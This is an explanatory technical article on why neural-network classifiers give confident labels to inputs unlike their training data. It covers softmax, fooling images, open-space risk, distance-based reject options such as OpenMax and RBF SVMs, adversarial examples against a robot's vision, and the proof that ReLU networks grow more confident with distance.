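# Confident misclassification of inputs far from the training data

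## Why classifiers label inputs unlike anything they were trained on

Machine-learning classifiers sort inputs into a fixed set of classes learned from labelled examples. Confident misclassification far from the training data happens when an input resembles none of those examples, but the classifier still gives it one of the known labels, with a reported probability close to 100%. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits returns a digit even when shown a photograph of a shoe or television static, because the digits 0 to 9 are its only possible answers. The problem is that it often reports a probability of 90% or more for that digit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, call low confidence on such inputs a minimal requirement for any classifier. A strange input should lead a medical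 system to refer the case to a human doctor, or a car to fall back on other sensors, and a confident wrong answer prevents this.

Some researchers add a separate rule that rejects inputs far from the training data. Others rely on the network's ordinary confidence, which is often somewhat lower on unfamiliar inputs even when it is still high. Still others change the model so that its confidence falls as inputs get farther from the training data. Judging these approaches requires an explanation of where the confidence comes from.

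### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{l_j}}$$

Here l_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) shows that adding a constant a to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of softmax by exp(a), which cancels. Suppose an image gets logits of 2 for "cat", −3 for "dog" and −3 for "horse". The confidence in "cat" is 98.7%. Subtracting 100 from each logit gives −98, −103 and −103, and the confidence in "cat" is still 98.7%. If logits measured how well an image fits each class, the second set would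 describe an image that fits none of them. Softmax loses that information because it only compares the classes with one another and has no term for "none of these".

Ordinary training does nothing to fix this, because the standard loss function (cross-entropy) also depends on the logits only through the softmax. The overall level of the logits can still help distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network's softmax confidence is 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. A score computed from the unnormalised logits separates the two much better, at 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image and 7.11 for the SVHN image. This is a single pair of images chosen to illustrate the difference.

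The exponential in the softmax also contributes, because it turns a modest gap between logits into high confidence, whatever produced the gap. If one of ten logits is 5 higher than the other nine, which are all equal, the confidence is 94%. If it is 10 higher, the confidence is 99.96%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the exponential's fast growth as a reason why networks seldom assign equal probabilities to all classes when the input is unfamiliar.

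An out-of-distribution input is one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". For a digit classifier, the term covers letters, photographs and pure noise, some of which are much closer to the training data than others.

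### Fooling images and rubbish

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would label with high confidence. They used LeNet, which had a 0.94% error rate on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Their main method was an evolutionary search that kept the best image so far for each class. At each step, it picked one of these images at random, mutated it and ran the result through the network. If the network assigned the mutant higher confidence for any class than it had assigned that class's current image, the mutant replaced that image. One version started from random noise and mutated each pixel independently. The other mutated a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating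 patterns.

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures, but on MNIST they got static and abstract strokes. Within 50 generations, every run with pixel-by-pixel mutation had found such images for all ten digits at 99.99% confidence or more. ImageNet was harder for this method, which reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes passed 99%. The pattern-making version reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Following the gradient of the network's output, without evolution, also produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99% confidence.

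The network was hardest to fool on ImageNet's dog and cat breeds. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it may be less overfitted on these classes because ImageNet has so many pictures of dogs and cats. They also suggest that softmax may be responsible, because an image that scores high for one breed of spaniel also scores high for the others, and softmax divides the probability among them. If softmax is the cause, the low confidence reflects the number of similar classes rather than how strange the picture is.

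Retraining on fooling images helped one network but not the other. Nguyen and colleagues added the images to the training set as an extra class and ran the search again. After fifteen rounds with LeNet, evolution still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had made with the same pattern-making method, into the fooling class. It had learned what the generator's images look like rather than how to recognise unfamiliar images in general.

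A search over thousands of generations proves that such images exist, but not that anyone would run into them by accident. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead fed several classifiers 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise, each the size of an MNIST image. They called these inputs "rubbish class" examples, meaning inputs that a person would put in none of the classes, and counted an error whenever any class received a probability above 0.5. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 samples.

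| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, maxout network with independent sigmoids | 68% | 87.9% |
| MNIST, softmax regression (no hidden layers) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| MNIST, RBF network | 0% | undefined |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Maxout units, like most network units in common use, behave linearly over large ranges of their input. A sigmoid turns a single logit into a probability without reference to the other classes, so ten sigmoids can all give low probabilities at once. Replacing softmax with sigmoids removed about a third of the errors, so softmax accounts for part of the failure, but most of it must come from the logits themselves.

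Goodfellow and colleagues attribute that larger part to linearity. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of its weights, so predictions become more extreme far from the data than near it. Hein and colleagues later proved a version of this for networks built from the common ReLU unit. An RBF network instead scores an input by its closeness to stored points, using a similarity of the form exp(−γ × squared distance), which falls toward zero with distance. The network therefore makes no confident predictions far from every stored point, which explains the 0%.

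The noise test uses inputs that no scanner would produce, because MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1 and roughly half the values in a Gaussian sample are negative. It shows that confident labels cover most of the surrounding space, but not how often a deployed system would receive an input from that space.

### Open-space risk

Nguyen and colleagues attribute their result to the size of the regions that a classifier assigns to its classes. A classifier of this kind divides the whole input space among its classes, and the region for a class may be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) had already proposed a way to measure this excess in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They studied support vector machines, which in their simplest form separate a class from everything else with a plane and label everything on one side positive, no matter how far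 away it is.

They call the space far from known data open space. Let f(x) equal 1 where a rule recognises the class of interest and 0 where it does not. Let O be the open space, and let S_o be a large ball that contains both the positively labelled open space and all the positive training examples. The open-space risk of f is

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

The formula gives the share of the positively labelled region that lies in open space. Scheirer and colleagues present it as one of several possible definitions.

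Suppose, in one dimension, that the positive training data fill the interval from 5 to 10 and the ball is the interval from −100 to 100. Take open space to be everything outside the support of the training data, as *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) does. A rule that labels everything above 5 as positive covers a length of 95 inside the ball, of which 90 is open space, so its risk is 90/95, or about 0.95. A rule that labels only the interval from 5 to 12 as positive covers a length of 7, of which 2 is open space, so its risk is 2/7, or about 0.29. Both rules label every training point correctly, so they have the same accuracy on familiar data despite their different risks.

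The result depends on the size of the ball and on where open space begins. If the ball runs from −1,000 to 1,000, the risk of the "above 5" rule rises to 990/995, while that of the interval rule stays at 2/7. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) draw a small ball of radius r around each training sample and count only the space outside all of these small balls as open. With r = 2 and the original large ball, the interval rule covers no open space, so its risk is zero, whereas the risk of "above 5" is still 88/95.

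Scheirer and colleagues take a ball of radius r_y around the training data and a larger one of radius r_o around that, and treat the shell between them as open space. In d dimensions, a classifier that labels half the space positive then has a risk of about 1 − (r_y/r_o)^d, which approaches 1 as the outer ball grows. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and with d = 784 the risk is already 0.9996 when the outer radius is just 1% longer than the inner one. But a rule that accepted only the inner ball plus a 1% margin would also score 0.9996, so in high dimensions the raw ratio barely distinguishes a cautious classifier from one that labels half the space positive. Scheirer and colleagues say that computing the ratio may be intractable, and they build their algorithm around a substitute.

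A deeper limitation is that the formula measures volume without accounting for how often inputs fall in each part of it. Scheirer and colleagues defend this with the principle of indifference, which treats all labels as equally likely when nothing is known about which is right. That is reasonable under ignorance, but it means that a high open-space risk does not predict frequent errors in use.

The lowest open-space risk is not always best. A rule that accepted only values from 5 to 10 would have zero open-space risk but would reject a genuine positive at 10.1. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define the open-set problem as minimising the sum of open-space risk and a weighted term for errors on the training data.

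### Scores that fall with distance

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) describes compact abating probability models, in which the probability of belonging to a class decreases as a point moves from known data towards open space. A threshold on this probability limits open-space risk by enclosing a bounded region around the data.

The one-dimensional case shows that a stricter threshold reduces risk only when the score falls with distance from the training data. The logistic function 1/(1 + exp(5 − x)) equals 0.5 at 5 and rises towards 1 above that, so accepting scores above 0.5 reproduces the "above 5" rule. Raising the threshold to 0.99 accepts everything above about 9.6, which discards most of the training data but keeps all the open space, so the risk rises from 0.95 to 0.996. If the score is instead exp(−d²), where d is the distance to the nearest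 training point, a threshold of 0.5 accepts roughly 4.2 to 10.8 with a risk of 0.25, and raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the risk to 0.11.

Softmax confidence need not fall as inputs get farther from the training data. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) notes that any increase in the top class score raises that class's probability, wherever the input lies, and cites the fooling images as evidence. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) likewise criticizes classifiers that treat distance from the decision boundary as a sign of certainty, because they give unknown inputs far from all known data a wrong label with high confidence.

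Bendale and Boult prove that thresholding a weighted sum of scores that fall with distance from the training data can make open-space risk arbitrarily small. They add that the threshold needed for zero risk may leave a classifier that generalises little or not at all. Goodfellow and colleagues found a related problem in their RBF network, whose units respond only near a particular point and perform poorly when an object from the training data is shifted or otherwise transformed.

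### Neighbouring problems and two measures

Poor calibration on familiar data is a separate problem. A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. This average covers only inputs like the training data, not noise, so a network could be perfectly calibrated on handwritten digits and still give an image of static a 99% chance of being a 5.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted each pixel of MNIST test digits by up to 0.25 in the direction that most increased the network's loss. A maxout network then mislabelled 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits, so each image had a correct label, unlike static, which belongs to none of the ten classes. Linearity may cause networks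 to misclassify both adversarial examples and static, but fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, but they could still fool it by taking a single small step from a noise sample in the direction that raised a class's probability.

Most experiments on unfamiliar inputs use one of two metrics. Mean maximal confidence is the average probability that the classifier gives its top class across a set of inputs. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

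A classifier's confidence can be much too high on unfamiliar inputs and still help distinguish them from familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed Gaussian noise to an MNIST classifier and got a mean confidence of 91%, which is a terrible estimate of the chance that the label is correct. But using confidence to detect the noise gave an AUROC of 0.90, because the classifier was usually even more confident on real digits. Confidence can also fail to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. When they trained a network to tag parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text, they tested it on weblogs, which are close to newswire in style. Its mean confidence on the weblogs was 93%, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

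## The case for rejecting distant inputs with a separate rule

A reject option is a rule that lets a classifier decline to label an input. Hein and colleagues remark that rejecting inputs with low softmax confidence will not help if confidence stays high far from the training data. Battista Biggio, Fabio Roli and other researchers at the University of Cagliari use a separate rule based on distance from the training data. They argue that part of the weakness lies in the final classifier, so engineers can fix that part without retraining the network beneath it.

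### Blind spots in malware detectors

The idea came from computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) describes attacks on classifiers that tell malicious PDF files from legitimate ones by counting keywords in the file's structure. The attacker starts with a malicious file and follows the gradient of the classifier's score until the file passes as legitimate. Deleting objects can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker may only add keywords. Even so, 5 to 10 additions almost always got a file past a linear support vector machine (SVM) with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

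An attack that follows the gradient can end up in regions with no training data. Training minimises errors on the data, so it hardly constrains the classifier's score in these regions, and whether the attack succeeds there is partly luck. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the attack towards places where legitimate examples are dense. They tested this by altering a handwritten 3 until a linear SVM classified it as a 7. The final image barely resembled a 7 without the extra term, but looked like a mixture of the two digits when the term was included.

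This suggested a defence in which the classifier encloses the legitimate class tightly and is penalised for "blind spots" (regions with little data that it labels legitimate), so that an attacker has to imitate legitimate examples. That may be impossible for a malicious PDF, which must still contain a working exploit. Biggio and colleagues expected this defence to cause more false alarms. In 2015 members of the group followed up with "one-and-a-half-class" classifiers, which combine anomaly detectors with ordinary two-class classifiers.

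### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult brought distance-based rejection to deep networks with OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax layer. They treat the network's logits for an image as a point and average the points for each class, using only training images that the network classified correctly. For each class, they then fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances between these points and their average. The fitted curve converts a new image's distance from the class average into an estimated probability that the image is an outlier.

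OpenMax uses these probabilities to scale down the logits of the few highest-scoring classes. The total amount removed becomes the logit of an additional class, "unknown", and OpenMax applies softmax to the enlarged set. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the top probability is below a threshold.

Distance from the class averages recovers some of the information that softmax discards, because a large shift in all the logits moves the point far from every average. The pattern of logits across classes also helps distinguish real images from fooling ones. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits of other sharks and large fish, whereas the search that produces a fooling image raises one class without reproducing the rest of the pattern. In one example, softmax gave a fooling image a probability of 1.0 for "baseball" and OpenMax gave it 0.00,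 while both gave a real baseball 0.94.

The average gain was much smaller than this example suggests. Bendale and Boult tested an AlexNet on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs from categories absent from its training data and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of about 4 percentage points. They left out adversarial examples because the result would depend on which ones they chose to generate. They expected OpenMax to reject a hammerhead image altered to be classified as a baseball, but not one altered to be classified as a great white shark, because the two sharks produce similar logits.

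### Two kinds of adversarial example

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) studied deliberate attacks on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects from a human teacher. The robot crops the object from the camera image and runs the crop through a network already trained on ImageNet. It takes 4,096 numbers, called deep features, from the network's penultimate layer and passes them to SVMs. Each SVM separates one class from all the others, and the robot chooses the class whose SVM gives the highest score. When the teacher corrects a mistake, the robot updates only the SVMs, because retraining the whole network would take too much computing power. A defence confined to the SVM stage would therefore suit the robot well.

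Whether such a defence can work depends on where an adversarial example ends up in the space of deep features. Melis and colleagues distinguish two cases:

- A blind-spot adversarial example has features far from all the training examples, in a region that the classifier nevertheless assigns to a class. They attribute this to the classification algorithm, and a better final classifier can catch it.
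- An indistinguishable adversarial example has features among the training examples of the wrong class. They attribute this to the feature representation, and only a different representation can fix it.

Their defence targets blind spots. It uses SVMs with an RBF kernel, the similarity score that falls to zero with distance, and accepts the top class only if its score is positive:

$$c^* = \arg\max_k f_k(z) \quad \text{if } \max_k f_k(z) > 0, \qquad \text{otherwise reject}$$

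Here z is the feature vector and f_k is the score from the SVM for class k. iCub can still use a rejected image by asking its teacher for the label.

### When the rule rejects distant inputs

The score of an RBF SVM is a weighted sum of similarities to training examples, plus a constant called the bias:

$$f_k(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \, e^{-\gamma \lVert z - z_i \rVert^2} + b_k$$

The z_i are the features of the training examples. Each y_i is +1 for an example of class k and −1 for any other, the α_i are non-negative weights that the SVM learns, and b_k is the bias. As z moves away from every training example, all the exponentials shrink to zero and the score tends to b_k. The rule therefore rejects distant features if every bias is negative. If even one bias is positive, the rule assigns all sufficiently distant features to a known class.

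Melis and colleagues justify their choice of kernel by describing RBF SVMs as compact abating probability models, whose scores fall with distance from the training data. But Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) prove in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* that the region an RBF SVM labels positive is bounded if and only if the bias is negative. With a bias of exactly zero, the score approaches zero from above or below depending on the training data, so a bounded region is not guaranteed.

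A one-dimensional example shows where the sign of the bias comes from. An RBF SVM with γ = 1, trained on a positive example at 0 and negative examples at −2 and 2, has a bias of about −0.34 and labels only points between roughly −0.94 and 0.94 as positive. If the labels are swapped, so that the positive examples are on the outside, every score changes sign. The bias is then about +0.34, and the SVM labels everything beyond roughly 0.94 in either direction as positive, however far away.

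Training one SVM per class usually produces the first arrangement, because examples of the other classes tend to surround that class. Mendes Júnior and colleagues found a negative bias in 98.5% of such SVMs on average across 22 datasets, compared with 50.3% of SVMs that separate one class from one other. But a single positive bias is enough to make the rule fail. If each bias independently had a 1.5% chance of being non-negative, a classifier with 28 classes would have at least one non-negative bias about a third of the time.

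Engineers can check the biases after training, and Mendes Júnior and colleagues also offer a way to control them. They add a term λb to the quantity that the SVM minimises, which pushes the bias down, and discard any value of λ that leaves the bias non-negative on validation data. Their modified SVM scored highest on most of their measures of open-set accuracy, although two competing methods scored nearly as well.

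A bounded region in feature space is still a weak guarantee. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) shows how easy the condition is to satisfy. If the inputs have a limited range, as pixels do, and the network uses bounded activation functions, then all its features fall inside some finite box. Any classifier can then meet the condition with a rule that rejects features outside the box, but no input produces such features, so the rule changes nothing. In practice, a rejection rule helps only if unfamiliar inputs produce features far from those of the training examples, and only experiments can establish whether they do.

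### Results on the robot

Melis and colleagues used two sets of photographs taken by iCub. iCubWorld28 has 28 classes, with four versions each of seven kinds of object, such as four different cups. iCubWorld7 has only one version of each kind. They took 100 examples per class and compared a linear SVM, an RBF SVM, and an RBF SVM with the rejection rule.

Their attack fixes a maximum change to the pixels and looks for the most confident mistake within that limit, whereas the usual attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The attacker knows the network and the SVMs, and follows the gradient back through both. Searching for confident mistakes is a harder test for a distance rule, because an example that barely crosses a class boundary is likely to be far from that class's training data, while one pushed further may end up close to it.

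The linear and RBF SVMs lost accuracy at similar rates as the permitted change grew. Adding a reject option to the RBF SVM slowed the loss in most cases. The RBF kernel alone brought little benefit, so the improvement came from rejection. The experiment did not include a linear SVM with a reject option, so it does not show how much the RBF kernel adds when the classifier can reject inputs.

The rejecting classifier's accuracy rose for very small changes. Melis and colleagues suggest that slightly altered images immediately become blind-spot examples, which the rule rejects. Larger changes gradually move the images into another class, where the rule accepts them. A stricter threshold, which raised each SVM's false-negative rate by 5%, improved security significantly but made the robot misclassify more unaltered images. Biggio and colleagues had anticipated this drawback for malware detectors.

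### Why the last layer is not enough

Melis and colleagues then made two small changes to each training image, one in a random direction and one in the adversarial direction, each a distance of 10 in pixel space. They measured how far each change moved the image's deep features in the network.

| Change to the image (size 10) | Average shift in deep features | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.022 | 0.002 |
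| Adversarial | 2.386 | 0.386 |

The adversarial change moved the features more than 100 times as far. These averages alone are not enough to tell whether an image has reached another class, because that depends on how far apart the classes are. The loss of accuracy under larger attacks is the evidence that many images do reach another class.

This limits any repair of the final classifier, because the classifier receives only the features. If an altered picture of a detergent bottle has the same features as a genuine picture of a cup, no rule applied to those features can reject the bottle without also rejecting the cup. Melis and colleagues conclude that their defence can only mitigate the problem. They recommend training the network so that small changes to an image cause only small changes in its features, which loses the convenience of leaving the network unchanged.

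### Checking several layers

In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, including some of the same group, try to improve rejection without retraining the network. An image whose features look normal at the last layer may still look odd at an earlier one, so they train an RBF SVM on each of three layers. Another RBF SVM combines all their class scores into a final score for each class. The system rejects an input if its highest final score does not exceed a threshold, set to reject 10% of unaltered images.

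The condition for rejecting distant inputs changes here because the combiner works on scores instead of features. When an input is far from the training data at all three layers, each of the three SVMs returns approximately its biases, so the combiner receives nearly the same numbers for all such inputs. The system rejects them only if the combiner's highest score for those numbers is no greater than the threshold, which a designer could check directly.

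Sotgiu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knows the defence. An attacker who ignores the rejection rule may produce inputs that the system rejects, which makes the defence look better than it is. Their attacker lowers the score of the true class and raises the score of the best wrong class, without counting rejection as a wrong class. They counted the system's response to an altered image as correct if it rejected the image or gave it the original label.

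Without an attack, the undefended network was slightly more accurate, because the defended systems rejected some good images. Under attack, both rejection methods were more accurate than the undefended network, and checking three layers worked slightly better than checking only the last. At some attack sizes, the last-layer method rejected more images but was still less accurate overall, because it made more mistakes on the images it accepted. Both methods failed at larger perturbations, when the altered images became indistinguishable from training examples at the layers being checked.

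Sotgiu and colleagues point out that every defence eventually fails as the attack grows, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class. The useful comparison is how large a change each defence withstands, and on that measure two additional layers gave only a small improvement.

Even that comparison may make the defence look stronger than it is. In *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) found that attacks on the three-layer system often got stuck in rejection regions where the gradient was close to zero. They worked around this by computing the gradient on a copy of the system with a smaller γ, which makes the score vary more smoothly. Biggio and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2013, when neural networks seemed to resist their attack largely because the score was flat over wide areas.

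FADER was designed mainly to make rejection faster. An RBF SVM compares each new input with many stored training examples, and the training procedure determines how many. FADER replaces the SVMs with RBF networks that have a fixed number of comparison points, and training adjusts the position and width of each point. For last-layer rejection on MNIST, this cut the number of points 73-fold, from 736 to 10, while accuracy on unaltered images went from 98.4% to 98.5%. On CIFAR-10, the number fell from more than 5,000 to 100, and accuracy from 91.5% to 91.1%. The three-layer system needed about 20 times fewer points on MNIST and 28 times fewer on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy dropped from 91.3% to 89.2%. Resistance to attack stayed comparable, so FADER reduced the computation needed for rejection but did not address indistinguishable examples.

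### Recent tests of distance-based rejection

Newer detectors often use other measures of distance in feature space. They all depend on stored training features, some of which are atypical. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that extreme training features weaken these detectors, and that pulling them towards the centre, where most features cluster, improves detection.

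Several recent tests use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the training average, adjusted for how widely the training features spread in each direction. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, compared it with softmax confidence on a CIFAR-10 network, setting each detector to flag 5% of familiar images. On SVHN images of house numbers, with no adversarial changes, the distance detector flagged 70% and softmax confidence flagged 53%.

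The advantage is larger when someone attacks the classifier without considering the detector. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested 14 models against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Softmax confidence separated clean images from altered ones with an AUROC of 0.023, far below chance, because the attack made the network more confident in the wrong class than it usually was in the right one. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.88. The paper describes success against an attacker who ignores the detector as weak evidence.

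In Borji's main experiment, an attack makes large, visible changes to an image while keeping the network's original label at a confidence of about 1.0. In a small trial, five people recognised 85% of the original images but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones. Neither softmax confidence nor the energy score, which uses the unnormalised logits, flagged any of the altered images, while the Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. But this result depended on the measure and the network. A detector based on the angle between an image's features and those of its nearest training examples flagged none, and on a vision transformer, a different type of network, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 43–50%.

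Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the quantity that the attack minimises. Detection on the original network fell from 100% to 0%, while at least 99% of the altered images kept their label. The attack also evaded a second detector that Borji had fitted on a separate set of data, so an attacker needs to know only that a distance detector is in use, not its exact parameters. The images were changed as much as before, but their features now lay close enough to the training data for the detector to accept them.

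## Why ReLU networks grow more confident with distance, and whether it matters in practice

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the confident labels their networks gave to noise to the networks' linearity. Hein and colleagues proved a version of this for ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, input). They showed that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. The proof makes almost no assumptions about training, so more data would not remove the effect.

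### From linear regions to certainty

A ReLU unit passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, each layer multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so the whole network does too. Its logits for an input x are Vx + a, where V has one row per class. Inputs that produce the same pattern share V and a, and they form a linear region. The proof follows a ray from the origin through these regions.

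1. The number of regions is finite, because N hidden units have at most 2^N patterns.
2. Each region is convex. Within a given pattern, a unit switches on or off at a flat boundary, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces.
3. The ray ends in one region and stays there. If it left a region and later came back, convexity would place the whole stretch in between inside that region, so it could never have left. The ray therefore visits each region at most once, and with finitely many regions there must be a last one.
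4. In the last region, the gap between the top logit and any other grows in proportion to distance. Let v_k be the row of V for class k, and let k be the class with the largest product v_k · x. For the scaled input αx, the gap to another class j is

$$l_k - l_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

5. The factor multiplying α is positive, so every gap goes to infinity and the confidence goes to 1:

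$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-(l_k - l_j)}} \to 1$$

The theorem requires that no region's V contain two identical rows, because the gap between those two classes would then stay constant along the ray. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network having identical rows unless its output is constant. The theorem also holds only for almost every direction, because two different rows can still give the same product with a particular x. These exceptional directions have zero volume.

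In a network with one input and one hidden unit, confidence can grow with distance in one direction and stay constant in the other. Suppose the unit outputs max(0, x − 2), the logit of class A is half that output, and the logit of class B is zero. When x is above 2, the logit gap is 0.5x − 1, so confidence in class A rises toward 1 as x increases. When x is below 2, both logits are zero, so confidence stays at 0.5 however far the input moves.

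| x | Logit gap | Confidence | Confidence with temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.711 |
| 200 | 99 | about 1 | 0.99995 |

The last column shows confidence after dividing the logits by 10 before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence called temperature scaling. This only delays the rise in confidence, because the gap between logits still grows without limit after the division.

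Leaky ReLU units, convolutions, residual connections and max or average pooling all keep a network piecewise affine, so the theorem covers them too.

### RBF networks do the opposite

Hein and colleagues also prove that an RBF network becomes uncertain far from its stored points. Its logit for class k is a weighted sum of similarities to the points x_i, with coefficients α_ki:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \alpha_{ki}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$$

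Let r be the distance from x to the nearest stored point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their coefficients, and let A be the largest of these totals. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K once

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

With γ = 1, two classes, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, this gives a distance of about 2.5, beyond which the confidence cannot exceed 0.51. Raising A a thousandfold increases the distance only to about 3.6, so the distance depends mostly on γ.

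These logits contain no constant term, which matters as much here as it did for the RBF SVMs. If each logit had a constant and the constants for two classes differed by 4, confidence far from the training data would settle at 98% instead of 50%.

### Which reject options fail

Hein and colleagues remark that a reject option will not help. This is true of any threshold on softmax confidence, because confidence along the ray eventually exceeds every threshold below 100%. It is not true of the rule Melis and colleagues use, which rejects an input if none of its RBF SVMs gives a positive score. Neither paper considers the two results together, but they imply that this rule rejects inputs that are far enough away.

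Suppose the SVMs use the features z from the layer just before the logits. The network computes each logit from z with a weight vector w_k and a constant c_k, so the logit gap has an upper limit:

$$l_k - l_j \le \lVert w_k - w_j \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert + |c_k - c_j|$$

By the theorem, the left side goes to infinity. The weights and constants are fixed, so the length of z must also go to infinity. The training features are fixed too, so z moves away from all of them, and the rule rejects the input if every SVM's bias is negative. The same growth in the features therefore produces both the network's softmax confidence and the SVMs' rejection.

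The network may become overconfident at distances much shorter than those the guarantee covers. If the two weight vectors differ by a vector of length 2 and the constants are equal, a feature vector of length 4.5 can produce a gap of 9, or 99.99% confidence with two classes. Training images may well have features of that length. In that case, the network can assign extreme confidence to an unfamiliar input whose features are still close enough to the training data for the SVMs to accept it.

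### The case for ordinary softmax confidence

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem, which concerns inputs scaled up without limit, does not apply directly to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, go further and argue that the low-dimensional intuition behind the theorem is misleading. In two dimensions, scaling up a training example is the most obvious way to make an outlier. With images, it is doubtful whether a digit with scaled-up pixel values should count as unfamiliar, and a program can easily check whether the values are in range.

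Pearce and colleagues therefore take "far" to mean images from an unrelated dataset with valid pixels. By this definition, softmax confidence separates unfamiliar from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, both in earlier studies and in their own experiments. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05 to the AUROC. Since softmax confidence does well above chance without these methods, ordinary training must produce some signal. Pearce and colleagues trace this signal to two effects.

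The arrangement of the classes in the last layer affects how well a network's confidence separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Training pushes the classes' weight vectors towards equal lengths and equal angles, so with three classes they point about 120 degrees apart. Each class's features cluster around its own vector, which leaves a wide low-confidence zone between the clusters. Pearce and colleagues tested the effect of this arrangement by training small networks on three MNIST digits, with the last layer's weights either frozen in different arrangements or trained freely. All reached about 99.5% accuracy, but only the networks with evenly spread or freely trained weights were good at detecting that pictures of clothing were unlike the training data.

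The other effect is filtering. A network trained on digits learns features that respond to strokes and loops. A shoe has few of these, or has them in combinations that no digit has, so its feature vector tends to be shorter and to point less directly along any class's weight vector. Under simplifying assumptions, including evenly spread weight vectors, which are taken here to have length 1, confidence becomes

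$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\, e^{-\lVert z \rVert \left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)}}$$

where θ is the angle between the features and the nearest weight vector. Take ten classes. A familiar image with features of length 10 and cos θ = 1 gets a confidence of 99.99%. An unfamiliar one with length 5 and cos θ = 0.6 gets 80%, which a threshold can catch.

The same formula shows why the mechanism fails under Hein and colleagues' construction. Doubling the pixel values roughly doubles the features of a ReLU network without changing their direction. The unfamiliar image's feature vector then has length 10, still with cos θ = 0.6, and the network's confidence rises from 80% to 99.3%.

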